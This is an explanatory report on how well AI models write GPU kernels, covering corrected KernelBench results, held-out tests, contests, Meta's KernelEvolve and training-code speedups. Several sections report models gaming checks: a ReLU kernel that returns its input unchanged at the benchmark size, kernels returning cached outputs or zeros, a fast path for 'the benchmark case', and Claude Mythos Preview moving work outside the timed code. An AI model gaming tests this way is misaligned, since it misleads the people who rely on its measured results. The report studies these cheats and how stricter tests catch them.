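Scaling Intelligence Lab has since revised its KernelBench benchmark. Dozens of the original Level 1 and 2 tasks took only microseconds on an H100, so the fixed overhead of launching a kernel could exceed its computation time. A model might then get a large speedup just by launching fewer kernels, and that speedup would shrink on realistically sized inputs. The lab enlarged the inputs so that most of these tasks take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

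The developers also repaired tasks whose operations cancelled each other out and added an optional tool for testing kernels on more varied random numbers. The revision did not change how PyTorch itself carried out matrix products.

### A faster baseline and hidden tests

The stricter re-measurement, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026), addressed both points. It tested seven models on H200 chips. Each model wrote five separate kernels per task without seeing any errors or timings, and the fastest correct one counted.

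Zhang and colleagues first changed the baseline by switching on TF32, a lower-precision number format, for PyTorch. An NVIDIA chip can multiply 32-bit matrices at full precision on its general-purpose cores or in TF32 on its much faster Tensor Cores. TF32 covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but keeps only about three significant decimal digits, which is enough for most neural networks. It can make a large matrix product up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code, but KernelBench left it off, so a generated kernel could get a large speedup by calling NVIDIA's own matrix library with TF32 on.

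Zhang and colleagues also tightened the correctness check. Many of the benchmark's inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so they are never large or negative. The researchers ran each kernel on the original inputs and on three altered versions, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They counted a kernel as wrong if it failed on any of the four, and excluded it from the average. They still measured speed on the original inputs.

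GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU shows why the negative inputs were needed. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so it does nothing to inputs between 0 and 1. When the input had the benchmark's size, 4,096 rows by 393,216 columns, the kernel returned it unchanged. For any other size, it ran a proper ReLU kernel. It passed the original check and scored 374x.

Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed this shortcut immediately. Testing more sizes would not have, because the kernel gave correct answers at every other size. Checking the speedup against the hardware's limits would also have exposed it. The matrix is 6.4 gigabytes, and an H200 needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to read it and write the result. For a real ReLU kernel to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have had to take at least a second.

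The tripled and shrunken inputs exposed a more innocent error. One kernel computed a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. When the two are nearly equal, the subtraction loses most of the significant digits. The result was accurate enough on the original inputs but off by as much as 0.236 on the tripled ones.

Zhang and colleagues also dropped three Level 2 tasks whose answer is always zero. One of them reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the row's average, which is now that same number, so the result is zero for any input. GPT-5.5's code for all three tasks skipped the calculation and returned zeros, scoring 71x, 34x and 235x. The answers were correct, but including them would have raised GPT-5.5's Level 2 average from 0.85x to about 0.98x.

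### Results on 247 tasks

These are GPT-5.5's results before and after the corrections. The original Level 3 figure is an estimate worked out from the other averages.

| Level | Original speedup | Corrected speedup | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Tasks using less memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37x | 0.90x | 52% | 82% |
| 2 | 1.67x | 0.85x | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | about 1.15x | 0.92x | 32% | 36% |
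| All | 1.43x | 0.88x | 53% | 66% |

At Level 2, nearly all of the drop in average speedup came from enabling TF32 in the baseline, which lowered it from 1.67x to 0.88x. The hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85x. At Level 1, the hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37x to 1.17x, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90x. Level 1 consists of single operations such as ReLU, which are the easiest to fake, and many of them involve no matrix product for TF32 to speed up.

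Zhang and colleagues also counted the tasks where a correction changed the result for at least one of the seven models. On 35 tasks, 26 of them at Level 1, a kernel previously counted as correct failed the hidden tests. On 59 tasks, the new baseline cut a speedup by half or more. Six tasks were in both groups, and about two-thirds of the benchmark's tasks were in neither.

No other model did as well as GPT-5.5:

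| Model | Average speedup | Correct | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88x | 98% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80x | 91% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61x | 90% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60x | 88% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57x | 94% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48x | 97% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47x | 94% | 41% |

Writing a correct kernel had become fairly easy for these models, but their kernels beat PyTorch only about half the time. The kernels can still be useful even with an average speedup below 1x. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks, so a user who timed both versions and kept the faster one would get better overall performance than from PyTorch alone.

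The real gains were mostly in memory-bound operations. GPT-5.5's kernel for one version of GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and used about half the memory, because it fused seven PyTorch kernels into one.

Memory use matters because a fast kernel is no help if the program no longer fits on the chip. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% raised peak memory use. Some models' attempts at optimization made both speed and memory use worse. For example, Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a network's weights so that the matrix library wouldn't have to rearrange them, but the library already did this with almost no overhead. The result used 1.81 times as much memory and ran at 0.26 times the speed.

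A few cheats passed even the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, then checked by hand the six that both models flagged. Four were cheats. One of them, by Kimi K2.6, paired predictions with the wrong targets and scored an 8.3x speedup. It passed because the result was averaged over about a billion random numbers, which made it nearly the same as with the correct pairing.

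### How far to trust the 0.88x

The exact figure depends on choices that other researchers could reasonably make differently. Zhang and colleagues allowed outputs to differ from PyTorch's by about 0.001. With a limit of 0.0001, GPT-5.5's Level 1 average rises from 0.90x to 1.25x, because the tighter limit rejects 16% of the tasks, mostly ones that add up long lists of numbers, for which GPT-5.5's kernels tend to be slow. Zhang and colleagues prefer the looser limit because adding numbers in a different order can legitimately change the result by more than 0.0001.

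The TF32 baseline is a fair standard for usefulness, since anyone can switch TF32 on. It is less clearly a fair test of the models, which received the original prompt. The correction changed only PyTorch's time, so a kernel that kept full 32-bit precision was compared with a baseline that used lower precision.

One Level 2 task, a large matrix product followed by four small operations, suggests that this happened. GPT-5.5 left the product to NVIDIA's library and fused the rest, and its version ran at 0.21x, or almost five times slower. Zhang and colleagues explain that the product takes up most of the time, so the fusion saves little. But that would give a speedup close to 1x. More likely, GPT-5.5's version ran its matrix product without TF32.

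The team's own experiment with 16-bit BF16 numbers avoids this problem. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, and the team prompted the models to optimize for that format. With BF16, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90x at Level 1, 1.63x at Level 2 and 1.12x at Level 3. On the task with the 0.21x result, it reached 1.70x. However, its kernels were correct less often, at 82% to 93% depending on the level.

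The choice of baseline also favored the models, because it was ordinary PyTorch rather than PyTorch's compiler. Zhang and colleagues expect that the compiler would widen the gap at Levels 2 and 3.

The 0.88x figure also describes models that got no feedback. Agents that can test and revise their kernels do better, as DeepSeek-R1 and METR's agent already did in 2025. Zhang and colleagues ran the models in May 2026, and newer models have come out since. The result is best read as a measure of how much the old method exaggerated, not of what AI systems can now do.

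Agarwal, Garg and Singhal also found real but modest gains in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (September 2026). They tested five model set-ups on Level 1. The best, a frontier model, wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 tasks. After independent checks, its kernels were faster than PyTorch on 22 of the 56 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.235x. The best open-weight model had three verified speedups.

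Agarwal and colleagues also found that KernelBench's check accepts an output of all zeros on 4 of 60 Level 1 tasks. This can happen when every correct value is so close to zero that the difference falls within the check's error tolerance. Two of their own kernels had benefited from this weakness before the researchers noticed it. One of them had scored 283x while writing only 0.3% of its output.

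### Gains that disappear in other settings

Zhang and colleagues changed the input values but not the input sizes, because they consider it legitimate to speed up a kernel by writing it for one size. If a kernel is written for exactly 64 channels, for example, the compiler can lay out every step in advance. But some users need code that works well at many sizes.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) tested that case on an Apple M1 Pro with ten scientific and twelve cryptographic tasks. The instructions required kernels that worked in any setting. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each improved a starting kernel over 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model received the current version's speed in a few settings and proposed a change, which the system kept only if the score rose. Gallego then ran the final kernel once in a setting not used during the search, such as a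 new input size or a different pattern of data.

Of 65 searches, 53 made the kernel at least 5% faster in the settings used for scoring. In 16 of those (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting. Ten of the 16 kernels ran slower there than the starting kernel, two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the original speed.

| Task | Model | Speedup in search settings | Speedup in held-out setting |
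|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sum in a cryptographic proof | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14x | 0.90x |
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95x | 0.23x |
| Multiplication in a binary number system | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.10x | 0.34x |
| Table lookups in a cryptographic proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5x | Wrong answer |

Nine of the 16 failures came from tuning the code only for the measured settings. For example, the sum-checking task used polynomials of degree 2 during the search and degree 3 in the held-out test. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case". The kernel read the degree at run time and then branched on it, which technically complied with the instruction not to hard-code such values.

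The binary multiplication kernel had no such branch. Claude Opus 4.7 had rewritten a subroutine to use more registers. In the measured setting, each thread ran three copies of the subroutine, which fit in the available registers. In the held-out setting, each thread ran 15 copies and the chip ran out of registers, a problem that would have been hard to spot by reading the code.

Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the starting kernel was already so close to the chip's memory limit in the held-out setting that no kernel could have been much faster.

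Three task descriptions had accidentally named the held-out setting, and four winning kernels passed with special code for it. When Gallego removed the hints and reran the searches, the special code disappeared in all four cases. One of GPT-5.5's kernels had achieved a 2.31x speedup in the held-out setting with the hint, but the new kernel found without the hint ran at 0.68x.

Gallego also worked out how many settings a search would need before its own score could be trusted. Suppose the settings are a random sample, and the search learns only whether each new version beats the last. With probability 1 − β, the measured score of the final kernel exceeds its true average by no more than

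r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ),

where B is the range of possible scores, k is the number of yes-or-no answers the search received, and N is the number of settings. For ten rounds, three settings and 95% confidence, r is 1.33 times B, so the guarantee is worthless. Getting r down to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings. This is a worst-case limit, and most of the kernels in the experiment did much better. But it explains why a single test in an unseen setting can be worth more than many rounds of measurement in familiar ones.

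The 30% figure is rough because Gallego ran each combination of model and task once, on one chip. When three of Claude Opus 4.7's searches were repeated, one failed in the same way through different code, and another never found its original speedup. The other 37 gains carried over, including speedups of 4.8x to 27x on the table-lookup task that held up in a different number system.

### From a faster kernel to faster training

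A kernel can be correct and fast in every setting without speeding up the program that uses it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested this on 43 KernelBench tasks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), who reprint the study in *SpecBench*, gave agents 100 steps to speed up each kernel. The agents could see only how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a model and measured how fast the model trained.

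In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster by itself but either training did not speed up or the training test failed. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and the rate was at least 70% for each model in the basic version of the experiment. The gap between the share of tasks with a faster kernel and the share with faster training grew from 26 percentage points after 10 search steps to 58 after 100.

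Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, but many may involve no cheating. A kernel can pass KernelBench without supporting the backward pass that training needs. Small gains are also hard to detect in training because of Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes 2% of the training time, making it 1.2 times as fast saves only 0.3%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide. The 73.8% is better evidence of how rarely gains measured in isolation carry over to training than of how often agents cheat.

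Asking the agents to review their own work for signs of cheating had mixed results. The cheating rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when they did so after every improvement, and to 61.5% when they did so at random after 15% of steps. Reviews after 10% or 20% of steps didn't help, and it is hard to see why 15% would work better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar test on agents that had been repeatedly and automatically redesigned. Later versions cheated less often, although the redesign process had never scored them on kernels.

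Agarwal and colleagues approached the same question by profiling seven AI workloads. The kinds of kernel they studied accounted for between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time. If all of those kernels became 1.235 times as fast, the median of the verified speedups at Level 1, the whole workload would take between 1.7% and 11% less time. The 58.2% came from recommendation systems, where looking up stored data about users and products takes up most of that share. On 12 new tasks drawn from such systems, the models beat PyTorch on five, with a median speedup of 1.552x. Agarwal and colleagues project that this would improve the whole system by 8.63%.

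## AI-written kernels against expert code and in production

An AI-written kernel can beat ordinary PyTorch code and still be worse than an expert's. Several studies from 2026 made harder comparisons, against specialist-maintained kernel libraries, NVIDIA's own inference software, and systems that companies already run. AI agents won some of these comparisons, mostly on newer or less common operations. They rarely beat expert code on large matrix products, which take up most of the running time in many models, so whole programs often gained much less speed than individual kernels did. Most of the results are for inference, not training.

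### How a kernel agent works

A kernel agent is a language model that can run commands, such as compiling or timing a program, and use the results to decide what to do next. Most agents in 2026 follow a similar loop:

1. Profile the current kernel to see how long each part takes and how busy the arithmetic units and memory are.
2. Find the bottleneck.
3. Rewrite the code to relieve it.
4. Compile the new version, compare its output with a reference program's, and time it.
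5. Keep the new version if it is correct and faster, and start again.

Some agents first write the kernel in Triton, a Python-like language whose compiler handles many hardware details. Once that version works, they translate it into CUDA, which gives finer control.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical fix by AI agents. A GPU's scratchpad memory has 32 banks, and each bank can deliver only one number at a time. One kernel kept its partial sums in a table of 16 rows and 32 columns. Consecutive numbers go into consecutive banks, so all the numbers in a column were in the same bank, and threads reading down the column had to wait for each other. The agents added an unused 33rd column, so each row started one bank after the row above. The 16 numbers in a column were then in 16 different banks, and the threads could read them all at once.

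Luo and colleagues at the Shenzhen company Intellifusion divided the loop among several agents. A planner proposed directions, several coders tried them in parallel on separate GPUs, and a synthesizer merged the best changes. When the coders got stuck, a researcher agent searched the web for ideas.

### The FlashInfer contest

FlashInfer is a library of GPU kernels for running language models. Teams in a 2026 contest at MLSys, a machine learning systems conference, had to use AI to write such kernels for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The tasks included sparse attention, in which each token draws on only selected earlier tokens, and the expert layers of a mixture-of-experts model.

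According to *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel for a matrix product in the related benchmark, but it ran at only 0.2x the speed of PyTorch's version, and at 0.6x in the best case.

Agents that could profile and revise their work did much better. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe how a University of Washington team won three awards from a field of 245 submissions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote every line of the team's kernels.

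In the agent-assisted category, a person told the agent what to work on next, usually in a single sentence, such as a suggestion to use Tensor Cores, but never opened the kernel's source code. In the full-agent category, the agent chose the strategy itself, but it still worked within a process that people had designed, with a profiler and a collection of notes on GPU programming.

For one type of attention kernel, the team came first in the full-agent category and second in the agent-assisted one. These were separate competitions, so the ranks don't show that the agent worked better alone. Kamahori and colleagues don't report speedups.

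Luo and colleagues report that their kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer ran 1.71x as fast as FlashInfer's in the official contest evaluation. The winner of the agent-assisted category reached 1.68x. The Intellifusion team could not receive a prize because of rules related to US export controls.

The humans on this team did not read or edit the kernel code either, but they stepped in when the search stalled. The agents tended to keep making small changes after these had stopped helping. They sometimes discarded a good idea because of an unrelated bug, and they overlooked useful examples online. Luo and colleagues found that a person with limited knowledge of GPU programming could often help the agents make progress again.

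### Real and false speedups above 1,000x

On their own B200, Luo and colleagues compared three kernels with both FlashInfer and the simple PyTorch reference code. The last column follows from the other two:

| Kernel | FlashInfer over PyTorch | Agents over PyTorch | Agents over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 47x | 93x | 2.0x |
| Sparse attention | 10x | 181x | about 18x |
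| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 52x | 1,101x | about 21x |

The 1,101x speedup is real, but much of it comes from a shortcut that the PyTorch code doesn't take. The task is to score all the earlier tokens and return the 2,048 with the highest scores. If there are 2,048 or fewer, the answer is all of them and no scores are needed, but the PyTorch code calculates them anyway. In the 69 of 128 test cases where this happened, the agents' kernel ran between 477x and 5,366x as fast as the PyTorch code. In the other 59, it ran between 107x and 756x as fast.

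Real programs can use this shortcut too, since many conversations are short. But a comparison with code that does unnecessary work is a poor measure of how well the agents wrote the rest of the kernel.

The large gains over FlashInfer on the two sparse-attention tasks also come from small jobs. The attention kernel handled at most eight tokens at a time and finished in 5 to 26 microseconds. At that scale, fixed overhead such as launching the kernel matters more than arithmetic, so a kernel specialized for tiny inputs has a large advantage.

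The agents gained less on the mixture-of-experts layer, where two large matrix products took about 77% of the time for the longest input. The agents wrote their own matrix routine, but on long inputs it was 2–7% slower than one built with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix code. The final kernel therefore used CUTLASS for those inputs.

Some early versions of the mixture-of-experts kernel showed false speedups of more than 1,000x over PyTorch. The test program ran each kernel repeatedly on the same input, stored at the same memory address. An agent exploited this with a kernel that saved the output of its first run and returned it, without calculating anything, when it was given the same address again. The saved output was correct, so the kernel passed the test.

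Luo and colleagues then instructed every agent not to use saved outputs or other tricks that depended on the test data. If a cache would also be useful in a real program, the agent had to report the kernel's speed with and without it. Nobody read the finished code, so the team relied on the agents to follow these rules and on the test program to catch violations. The contest's official evaluation provides a separate check, but the team reports its result only for the mixture-of-experts kernel.

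### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta built an agent system called KernelEvolve mainly to write kernels for the models that choose which ads to show. According to its paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), writing kernels by hand had become hard to sustain. Meta uses more than 1,500 ad-ranking models on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write one kernel for one type of chip, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

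For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than having a fast one. Its ad models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. This adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a request that has to finish in under 100.

KernelEvolve writes kernels in Triton and several other languages. The documentation for MTIA chips is private, so no public language model has learned to program them. The system therefore looks up the relevant manual pages and adds them to the model's prompt. It also saves lessons from earlier searches and uses them in later ones.

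One search, for a one-dimensional convolution, ran for 300 steps. A convolution slides a small set of weights along the data, here a record of a user's past activity. The first working kernels took about 0.5 milliseconds on an H100, slower than PyTorch's 0.34 milliseconds. The best took about 0.15 milliseconds.

Meta's engineers compared the finished kernel with two baselines. One was PyTorch's ordinary one-dimensional convolution. The other was a common workaround that reshapes the data like an image, so that PyTorch can use the chipmaker's well-tuned image code:

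| Chip | Speedup over the ordinary version | Speedup over the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77x | 1.35x |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30x | 1.62x |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75x | 1.25x |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54x | 1.06x |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54x | 4.71x |

The workaround reduces the gain on every chip, but the new kernel is still faster because it avoids rearranging the data before and after the convolution. The gain is largest on Meta's own chip, where experts have had the least time to tune the existing code.

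These speedups are for the data size that Meta uses. On a much larger size, outside the search's target, the H100 kernel ran at 0.49x the speed of the workaround. KernelEvolve therefore keeps the library version and uses it whenever the new kernel is slower.

Other kernels show a similar pattern. One that combines pairs of features ran 2 to 4 times as fast as the PyTorch compiler's version for models with up to 64 features, but the advantage almost disappeared for larger models. Another, which fuses a neural network layer with the steps after it, had speedups of 2.0x to 2.6x on small batches and 1.2x to 1.4x on large ones.

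Meta's later blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reported gains for whole models. An ads model called Andromeda handled over 60% more inference requests on NVIDIA GPUs. The baseline was fairly strong, since it already used PyTorch's compiler and NVIDIA's libraries. Another ads model trained at least 1.25x as fast on MTIA chips, but the post doesn't specify what code the new kernels replaced in that case.

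By Amdahl's law, the whole model can run 1.6x faster only if the improved parts took at least 37.5% of the original running time. Such gains are possible in ad models because they contain many unusual operations that no chipmaker has tuned. Meta doesn't list the kernels behind either result, so it isn't clear how much each kernel contributed.

### Kernels for several GPUs

Large models run on many GPUs that exchange data as they work. A kernel that handles both the computation and the exchange can overlap the two, but it is harder to write. If one GPU reads a number before another has finished writing it, the answer is wrong, and if two GPUs wait for each other, the program never finishes.

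Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) tests models on 87 problems of this kind, many of them from software for training or running language models. The baseline is PyTorch code that exchanges data through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. The model has to replace it with a kernel that moves data directly between GPUs in the same server. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline |
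|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 28 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, best of three | 36 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one attempt | 24 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, best of three | 30 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with tools and feedback | 35 | 26 |

GPT-5.5 solved just under a third of the problems on its first attempt. Weaker models often wrote code that didn't compile, while stronger ones more often wrote code that ran but gave the wrong answer, because they made mistakes about which GPU held which data or the order in which the GPUs communicated. Feedback helped Gemini 3 Pro fix simple mistakes, but the model stopped improving after about 20 rounds.

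Even the successful kernels ran much slower than the hardware allows. One that combined a matrix product with an exchange of data took 88 microseconds, compared with 321 for the baseline. Together AI estimates that the hardware could do it in 5 microseconds.

Three of the generated kernels were faster than any public version, but nobody had published an optimized version of any of the three. Together AI checked them on four H100s with 100 random inputs. One of them, written by Gemini 3 Pro, calculates how likely a language model was to choose each token, a training step in NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software. The model's vocabulary is split across the GPUs, and the old code copied the full vocabulary's scores to every GPU before discarding most of them. The new kernel avoids that copying.

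GPT-5.5 wrote the other two. One is for Hyena, an alternative to attention, and loses some of its advantage on longer inputs. The other removes duplicate objects when a model tracks things in a video.

### From one kernel to a whole model

*KForge* (2026) tested how much a kernel agent could improve software that experts had already tuned. The baseline was TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a B200. NVIDIA releases some of the ten kernels that took the most time, including the ones for attention, only in compiled form. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote three of the others, whose source code was available.

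With eight requests at a time, the three new kernels ran at 1.13x, 1.08x and 0.99x the speed of the originals. The whole system produced 2.12% more tokens per second, and this gain was consistent, since repeated runs differed by less than 0.1%. However, the developers had turned off TensorRT-LLM's autotuner because it chose different kernels from run to run. With the autotuner on, the gain might be larger or smaller.

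The separate kernel timings don't fully explain the 2.12% improvement. The system takes about 3,070 microseconds to produce one token for each of the eight requests, and the new kernels shortened this by 64 microseconds. The best of them saved 0.32 microseconds per call. The model has 24 layers and probably calls the three kernels about 100 times per token, which would save at most 32 microseconds. The rest may come from changes in how the kernels share registers and fast memory with neighboring kernels, which a test of one kernel alone doesn't measure.

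KForge did much better on a chip for which experts have written less software. On an Intel Arc B580, its kernels for 37 KernelBench tasks averaged a 5.13x speedup over the faster of PyTorch's ordinary and compiled versions. Part of that speedup may come from lower precision, because the kernels used 16-bit matrix products, while KernelBench's tasks normally use 32-bit numbers.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4LLM*, measured much larger gains for whole language models, also in inference. Their system profiles a model, rewrites the parts that take the most time, and accepts a new kernel only if it speeds up the full model. The baseline is ordinary PyTorch:

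| Model | Speedup on A100 | Speedup on H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.03x | 3.78x |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.19x | 2.55x |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86x | 2.22x |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.79x | 1.92x |
| Mamba (2.8B) | 8.09x | 28.64x |

On the A100, the new kernel for applying Llama's attention to the prompt ran 2.40x as fast as PyTorch's. The gains for the two full Llama models were smaller, at 1.86x and 1.79x.

Mamba is a type of language model that uses a different mechanism instead of attention. Its 28.64x speedup is due in large part to a slow baseline. The PyTorch baseline took 959 milliseconds on the A100 and 1,446 on the H100, although the H100 is the faster chip. It must therefore have spent much of its time on something other than arithmetic, probably on launching many small kernels. LLM4LLM's kernels matched or beat experts' existing fast Mamba kernels in several settings, but by far less than 28x.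 For attention, the expert kernels were still faster in some settings.

Zeng and colleagues also describe a convolution kernel that helped in isolation but slowed down the full model. It ran much faster than PyTorch's when its input came from main memory. In the full model, the previous layer had just produced that input, so it was still in the cache. PyTorch's version no longer had to wait for the data, and the new kernel lost its advantage. Another kernel read past the end of its data. This did no harm in the test, where the neighboring memory happened to be readable, but it crashed the full model.

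*Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to KForge, shows why the whole-model gains are often small. The team recorded the operations in four models as they ran on a small NVIDIA computer, then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a replacement for each. The new kernels beat PyTorch on 13 of the 24 operations for which PyTorch uses open-source code, but on only one of the nine for which it uses NVIDIA's own libraries.

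Those libraries handle the operations that take the most time. For three of the models, this table compares the largest operation with the new kernel that saved the most time. The savings follow from Amdahl's law, and all percentages refer to the time spent in the recorded operations:

| Model | Largest operation | Speed of its new kernel | Most useful new kernel | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
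| ResNet-50 | Convolution (53%) | 1.00x | Addition (14%), 1.26x | 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Matrix products (90%) | 0.25x | Softmax (6%), 2.83x | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Matrix products (94%) | 0.62x | Convolution (0.4%), 1.29x | 0.1% |

In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, attention took 27% of the time, and the new attention kernel was almost 50 times slower than PyTorch's. Kernel Forge keeps the PyTorch version when the new kernel is slower, so a bad kernel doesn't slow the model down. But the search still costs money, and Brodsky and colleagues recommend spending less on operations that take little time.

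An agent may find larger gains when it can change more than individual kernels. The University of Washington team also built VibeServe, in which agents write the whole program that runs a language model, including the part that decides which requests to process together. Kamahori and colleagues report that it matched the leading open-source programs on a common, heavily tuned set-up and ran 1.69x to 6.27x as fast on less common ones.

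### Inference and training

In November 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had written nearly all the kernels needed to process prompts on AMD's MI355X chip. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that the work took about three days, while moving to a new chip had previously taken up to 12 months. The two figures may not cover the same amount of work, since the three days were for one model and only for prompt processing. The result is a saving in engineering time and doesn't show that the kernels are faster than an expert's.

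The same month, Together AI launched Together Compiler, a product in which agents rewrite inference kernels. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports that the product generated up to 3.7x as many tokens per GPU on the same AMD chip, by the company's own measurements. An engineer has to approve each change before customers' requests run on it.

Results for training are much rarer. Meta's 1.25x speedup is for an ads model on its own chips. KernelEvolve also sped up one step of the backward pass by 17x on those chips, but the paper doesn't report how much that saved in a full training run. For a frontier language model, the clearest published result is still Google's 1% saving on Gemini training, which came from better tile sizes for a human-written kernel.

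Training is also harder to speed up. When a language model serves a few users, it generates one token at a time for each, so fixed overhead and memory traffic take up much of the time, and fusion reduces both. A training run processes thousands of tokens at once, so more of the time goes to large matrix products, which agents have had the least success speeding up. Meta's fused layer likewise gave a smaller speedup on large batches than on small ones.

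## AI agents speeding up whole training programs

A kernel agent can speed up only the part of a program it works on. In several tests since 2025, agents were given a complete program that trains a small neural network and could change its kernels, data loading, network design and training schedule. The speedups range from about 1.01x to 70x, largely because some programs started out slow and others were already well tuned. Claude Opus 4.8 made one such program about 33 times as fast. On another, which people had been improving for almost two years, it cut the training time by about 1.5%.

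### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a Claude model receives code that trains a small language model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while ensuring it still passes the correctness checks, so it rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

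The early timings had a flaw. Training time depended on the machine's CPU, its general-purpose processor, and different runs had used different types. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the test on a single type of CPU, with about 30 attempts per model:

| Model | Earlier score | June 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0x | 4.0x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5x | 6.6x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x | 16.5x |
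| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4x or 51.9x | 60.8x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8x | 50.7x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.6x |

Mythos Preview has two earlier scores, 51.9x in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) and 42.4x in the June list, which doesn't explain the change. Some scores rose by more than 40% on the new set-up, but the newer models still scored far higher than the older ones.

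Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 because it typically judged the result good enough after one more round of improvements and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the test partly measures persistence. Anthropic did not run the test for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many similar tasks.

Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not represent a real-world training speedup. If the starting program takes 52 minutes and a model's version takes one minute, the speedup is 52x. The same final version would count as 13x if a person had already brought the starting program down to 13 minutes, and as 1.1x if experts had brought it down to 66 seconds.

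A related test shows how fast such multiples grow when the starting code is poor. A model has to speed up a kernel, and Anthropic equates a 4x speedup with one hour of human work, 200x with eight hours and 300x with forty. After the first eight-hour day, four more days of work therefore add only a further factor of 1.5. Mythos Preview reached 399x.

The multiples are more useful for comparing models with each other and with people on the same task. Mythos Preview's result was about 15 times as fast as Opus 4's on the same CPU, and well beyond what a skilled person achieves in a working day. But the human figure for the training test covers only eight hours of work, so it doesn't show how far a person would get in a week.

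Anthropic has not published how much of the speedup came from low-level code. The program probably does much or all of its work on the CPU, since a program that kept a GPU busy would depend on the CPU much less than this one does. Frontier training runs, by contrast, spend most of their time in GPU or TPU kernels, which experts have already tuned.

Mythos Preview also cheated by moving all the relevant work into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up the result. Anthropic excluded the invalid attempts from the scores and had people check the highest-scoring attempts.

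### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The program began as a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and each entry must reduce the model's error in predicting unseen text to a fixed target. METR analyzed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

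METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from:

| Source of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6x |

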